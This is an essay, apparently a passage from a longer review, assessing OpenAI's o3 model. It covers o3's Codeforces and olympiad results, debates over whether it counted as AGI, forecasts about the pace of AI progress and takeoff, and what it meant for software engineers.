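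This method seems reasonable, and its treatment of time probably favored the humans. OpenAI says o3's rating would have been higher if the calculation had used its actual thinking time, with enough computers. Allowing ten submissions also had a limited effect. According to the results for each problem, o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems, 62 of them on the first submission.

Generating 1,162 programs per problem mattered much more. If OpenAI had submitted one randomly chosen program per problem, o3 would have solved about 46 on average instead of 73. On 27 of the problems it solved, more than half of its programs were wrong. On one of them, only 6 of the 1,162 were right, and the scoring function still ranked a right one first. The rating measures o3 combined with a large amount of computing and a good method of choosing among its answers. OpenAI did not give a rating for o3 with a single attempt,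 which is closer to what a customer would use.

o3 also found different things hard from what people do. One problem that it solved had a difficulty rating of 1300, easy by the standards of these contests, but only 10% of its programs for that problem worked. It did slightly better, at 12%, on a problem rated 3300. In the same contest as the easy problem, it failed one rated 2000, for which just one program of the 1,162 was right. A person with a rating of 2727 would very rarely fail a problem like that, so the rating is a poor guide to which problems o3 could solve.

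The rating itself is also somewhat uncertain. OpenAI's December chart gave o1 1891, but the February paper gives it 1673. The two figures may come from different versions of o1 or different contests. Either way, a gap of 218 points suggests that we should not take the difference between 175th and, say, 300th place very seriously. *Solvita* (2026), which estimates ratings for other AI systems in a similar way, says that its figures are not official Codeforces ratings.

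OpenAI also entered a specialized version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), under the same time limit as the students. It scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave the same six problems to a newer version of o3 than the one in the Codeforces test. o3 generated 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that the model had spent the most computing on. Human contestants were also limited to 50 submissions per problem. o3 scored 395.64, above the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal.

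## Whether o3 was AGI, and what it meant for timelines

Few people said outright in December 2024 that o3 was AGI. Mowshowitz names two. Yana Welinder based the claim on o3's ARC-AGI-1 score and later weakened it to "partial AGI". Evan Mays posted that o3 was AGI and then deleted the post. He worked on OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses whether the company's models are becoming dangerous.

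Adam D'Angelo, a member of OpenAI's board, wrote that it was "wild" that o3's results were public and the market still wasn't pricing in AGI. Elon Musk agreed. Mowshowitz also accepted this claim about investors, though he didn't think o3 was AGI. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, beat the Nasdaq index by about 3% on the Monday after the broadcast, but had lost most of that gain by the time he finished the post. He still didn't believe that investors had priced in AGI.

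François Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's report that he did not think o3 was AGI yet, because it still failed some very easy tasks. Even with the larger amount of compute, it missed about 9% of the public puzzles, which people find straightforward. Chollet also wrote that AGI will be here when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, also thought people were reading too much into the puzzles. He said people in AI had long claimed that some benchmark required superintelligence, then been underwhelmed by the model that beat it. Gary Marcus denied that o1 was a general-purpose reasoner. He also liked another critic's question about why OpenAI was spending billions on GPT-5 if o3 was AGI. Mowshowitz thought this was a bad question because a company can work on reasoning models and ordinary ones at the same time, then combine them.

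### Why Mowshowitz said no

Mowshowitz thought o3 would be AGI if it were as good at most tasks as it was at mathematics and programming, but that it clearly wasn't. He added that OpenAI would have talked about o3 very differently if it had built an AGI. His last reason was that o3 was trained with reinforcement learning, which needs a way to grade each attempt. A program can check a number or run some code far more easily than it can judge an essay, so reasoning models should be strongest in mathematics and programming, as o1 had been.

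The point about OpenAI's behaviour is the weakest of these. One of the company's staff had briefly made the claim, and a company can misjudge its model or have reasons to keep quiet. The point about training is better, because it predicts where o3 would do badly. After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Mowshowitz collected reports from users who found it awful at a writing task, poor at translating poetry and unable to play charades, all tasks that a program can't easily grade.

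But o3 lost a game of Connect Four, and it won only one of three tries at an unusual tic-tac-toe position. A program can grade both games perfectly, so ease of grading doesn't fully explain which tasks o3 does well. Presumably OpenAI also has to train the model on a task, or something close to it, before the model gets good at it.

In a comment under Mowshowitz's post, a reader disputed the first reason. The reader argued that o3 had no long-term memory and could not keep learning from experience. OpenAI had not designed it for messy tasks in which it would have to find the relevant information on a network and ignore the rest, and it probably couldn't stay on task for very long. The reader thought that a model as good at everything as o3 was at mathematics would still be far short of AGI, and possibly years away from transforming the economy.

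The reader seems to be right, at least by the definition Mowshowitz gave a few months later. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?* (2025), an interview with the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, Mowshowitz described AGI as something one can plug in anywhere to do all the cognitive work. An employee who forgot everything each evening could not do most jobs, however well they did on exams.

Ajeya Cotra raised a related doubt in December, asking whether o3 could work for a long time on a project with little feedback, such as planning a wedding. Mowshowitz predicted that o3 would be great at planning "a" wedding if it had the right tools, which would take a lot of engineering to set up. He expected the hard part to be finding out what a particular couple wanted and handling them on the day. As far as he knew, nobody had tried it.

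Mowshowitz did concede that it was plausible o3 was AGI-level at coding, which he called "the important one". He wrote that if a company had AGI-level coding, AGI in general probably wasn't far behind. Part of the reason is that AI research consists largely of writing and running code, so a model that does this well can help build its successor.

Another reader answered that 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified is not mastery, but expected one or two more upgrades to be enough. Later evidence supports the objection, since the released o3 was a very useful assistant but well short of a research engineer. According to Labenz, OpenAI reported that o3 could complete a little over 40% of the code changes its research engineers had recently written. Programmers told Mowshowitz that o3 was excellent at planning a program and finding bugs, but that other models were better at writing the code.

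### Making tests that AI fails

The economist Robin Hanson thought it was a good idea to find things AI can't do and measure its progress on them. But he called it "crazy wrong" to declare AGI whenever an AI reached human level on the latest such metric. He said there had already been dozens of these metrics and might be dozens more before AGI.

Mowshowitz asked two AI models to list the past cases. o1 came up with 15 and Claude with 30, so he accepted that there had been dozens. But he didn't feel that there were dozens more tests left to make like ARC, which its designer had meant to be hard to do without general intelligence.

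We can check this against *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from two years later. Its questions are meant to be ones that almost anyone can answer and that AI still gets wrong. There are 544 of them, in groups of four close variants. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

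The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

Hanson was right that the supply of such tests would not run out soon. Whether there have been dozens depends on whether *Humanity's First Exam*, which covers 20 kinds of task, counts as one metric or twenty. But the way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions gives Mowshowitz some support. A question qualified if at least one of five models, some of them small, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Even on questions selected this way, the best models got nearly all of them right on a single try. It has become hard to write a simple question that they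 usually fail. By Chollet's test, AGI had not arrived by November 2026, but the remaining weaknesses, at least on single questions, were largely in vision and consistency. The exam does not cover long projects.

### Tyler Cowen's "AGI day"

The most prominent claim that o3 was AGI came when the model was released. On 16 April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously", in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He told readers to ask it lots of questions, then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. Unlike D'Angelo, he thought investors had already priced in rapid progress. He did not expect AGI to be much of an event, because people would take a long time to learn to use it.

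Cowen soon softened this. In Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), he said he didn't mind if others preferred not to call o3 AGI. He granted that simple questions could trick it, but maintained that it beat people "pretty much across the board". His examples were questions about why Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, why David Burliuk's early paintings cost more than his late ones, and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee.

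Mowshowitz answered that o3 was "definitely not AGI, not by 2025 definitions". He thought Cowen had picked the kind of question o3 was best at, one that requires finding and combining many details. The underlying answers seemed obvious to him: an artist's early work often costs more because it came first, and tariffs hurt Knoxville's manufacturers because they import parts, as manufacturers do everywhere. He suggested that Cowen was impressed because Cowen also works by absorbing huge amounts of detail.

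The details weren't always right, either. A reader of Mowshowitz's review checked o3's answer about Burliuk, which said that people had reportedly used his early canvases to patch chicken coops. The page it linked to said that tenants had let chickens damage the paintings. The error is small, but Cowen's case depended on o3 being better than human experts at answering this sort of question, and an expert can be relied on not to invent such a detail.

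Marcus (2025) called Cowen's argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. Ethan Mollick, a business professor whom Willison (2025) quotes, didn't know whether o3 was AGI because the definitions were so unclear. He proposed "Jagged AGI" for a system that is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable in others that it takes an expert to know which are which. That fits the evidence better than a yes or a no, but most people wanted the term AGI to mark the point where the expert is no longer needed, which "Jagged AGI" does not do.

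One argument against Cowen has weakened since it was made. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed ARC-AGI-2 and its successor as clear reminders that the best models were not close to AGI, but by late 2026 the best models had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2.

### How long the next jump would take

In his December post, Mowshowitz comes closest to forecasting AGI when he writes that "AGI likely isn't far behind." He gives no year, but he does make an argument about how quickly the next model would come.

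Jason Wei of OpenAI had pointed out that o3 came only three months after o1, whereas a new model used to take a year or two. Mowshowitz thought three months understated the gap, because OpenAI had presumably finished safety testing o1-preview before announcing it on 12 September, but announced o3 when testing was only starting. He estimated the gap between equivalent stages at four to five months, which he still found "scary fast".

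He also expected a similar jump to an "o4" to take substantially longer, unless o3 was good enough to speed up AI research itself. In his view, much of the improvement had come from letting o3 spend over $1,000 on a task, and nobody could repeat that kind of increase many more times. At the prices in ARC Prize's first report, the larger run cost about $3,400 a puzzle, and another 172-fold increase in compute would bring that to nearly $600,000. The method was also new, so OpenAI had presumably found the easy improvements first.

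On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview made almost four-fifths of its gain over o1 in the cheaper run, which weakens the argument about spending. Some of that gain may have come from training on ARC puzzles. Spending mattered more on Codeforces, where o3 would have solved far fewer problems with a single attempt at each.

The forecast was accurate for about a year. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August, but never released a full o4. The models available to customers became much cheaper in that time, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath did not jump again as they had from o1 to o3.

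Progress in 2026 was much faster, and by September the best model had nearly finished even the hardest tier of FrontierMath. AI's help with AI research, the exception Mowshowitz had allowed for, may be part of the reason. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. All of the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The estimate doesn't show that o3 sped up AI research in 2025.

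### Whether a takeoff had begun

Mowshowitz told readers to start believing in slow takeoffs, "because it sure looks like you're in one". He was endorsing a message from the pseudonymous commentator Teortaxes that quoted AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition. In AI forecasting, a takeoff is the period in which AI progress transforms the world. Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

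Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means growing 100%. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that people will predictably take "slow" to mean there will be more time, and suggests the terms "smooth" and "sharp" takeoff instead.

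World output has not grown fast enough so far to show a takeoff of this kind. If the four years began in December 2024 and output grew by 3% in each of the first two, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the last two to double. The four years could start later, but then they had not begun when Mowshowitz wrote.

One reader of the post replied that takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, and that o3 made this more likely. The reader expected world output to double within a year once there was superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. For takeoff to count as slow, weaker AI would first need several years to spread through the economy and double output, and it won't have that time if superintelligence is only a few years away. This is a good objection, because very rapid AI progress then counts against a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense,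 while Mowshowitz seems to treat it as a sign that one has begun.

Part of the trouble is that he used the term in two ways. Elsewhere in the post he wrote that if OpenAI had trained o3 mainly on data that o1 generated, that would be "rather directly" a form of slow takeoff and of recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help make better ones. He said he didn't know if OpenAI had done this. A company could train models this way for years without any visible effect on world output.

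By April 2025 he sounded more cautious. When Labenz asked him in the Cognitive Revolution interview if AGI and recursive self-improvement were here, he answered "no, and mostly no". He called the released o3 a leap in tool use more than in intelligence. He said it would have astonished him two years earlier, and certainly four, but that didn't make it AGI. He suspected that existing models could already do much more for science if people were better at setting them up. But he said AI was "not even close" to an explosion of progress that didn't have to wait for physical experiments.

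### Programmers

Mowshowitz was more definite about programming. He did not think software engineering had fallen to AI, but he was sure it would be transformed. He wrote that anyone writing code line by line in two years would be "a dinosaur". He advised software engineers to move into software architecture (deciding how the parts of a program fit together) and otherwise to keep their current jobs.

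One person went further and, in a message with 6.4 million views, told software engineers three years into their careers to quit now because the field would not exist in a year and a half. The advice may not have been entirely serious. When someone replied that this kind of thinking would make engineers valuable in a year and a half, the person answered, "That's what I'm hoping." Hanson said he would bet against the prediction. A programmer who commented under the post reported that the models then available had solved approximately none of the problems in their daily work, and that talking to Claude was about as useful as typing into an empty text file.

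Hanson would have won his bet, since programming plainly still existed as a field when the year and a half ran out in June 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) reports on 802 developers at a single firm. The firm had told them to double their output with AI, and they did, with no rise in the share of changes that it later reversed. Data from one firm can't show how many programmers the industry now hires.

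Mowshowitz's two-year prediction runs until 30 December 2026 and looks about right. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, also from July, describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, which nobody could do line by line.

His career advice looks less safe. Four months after he gave it, Mowshowitz reported that o3 did its best programming work as the architect. Paul Gauthier, who runs a well-known coding benchmark, had o3 plan the changes and the cheaper GPT-4.1 write them. The pair scored 83%, a record on the benchmark, and cost much less than o3 alone.
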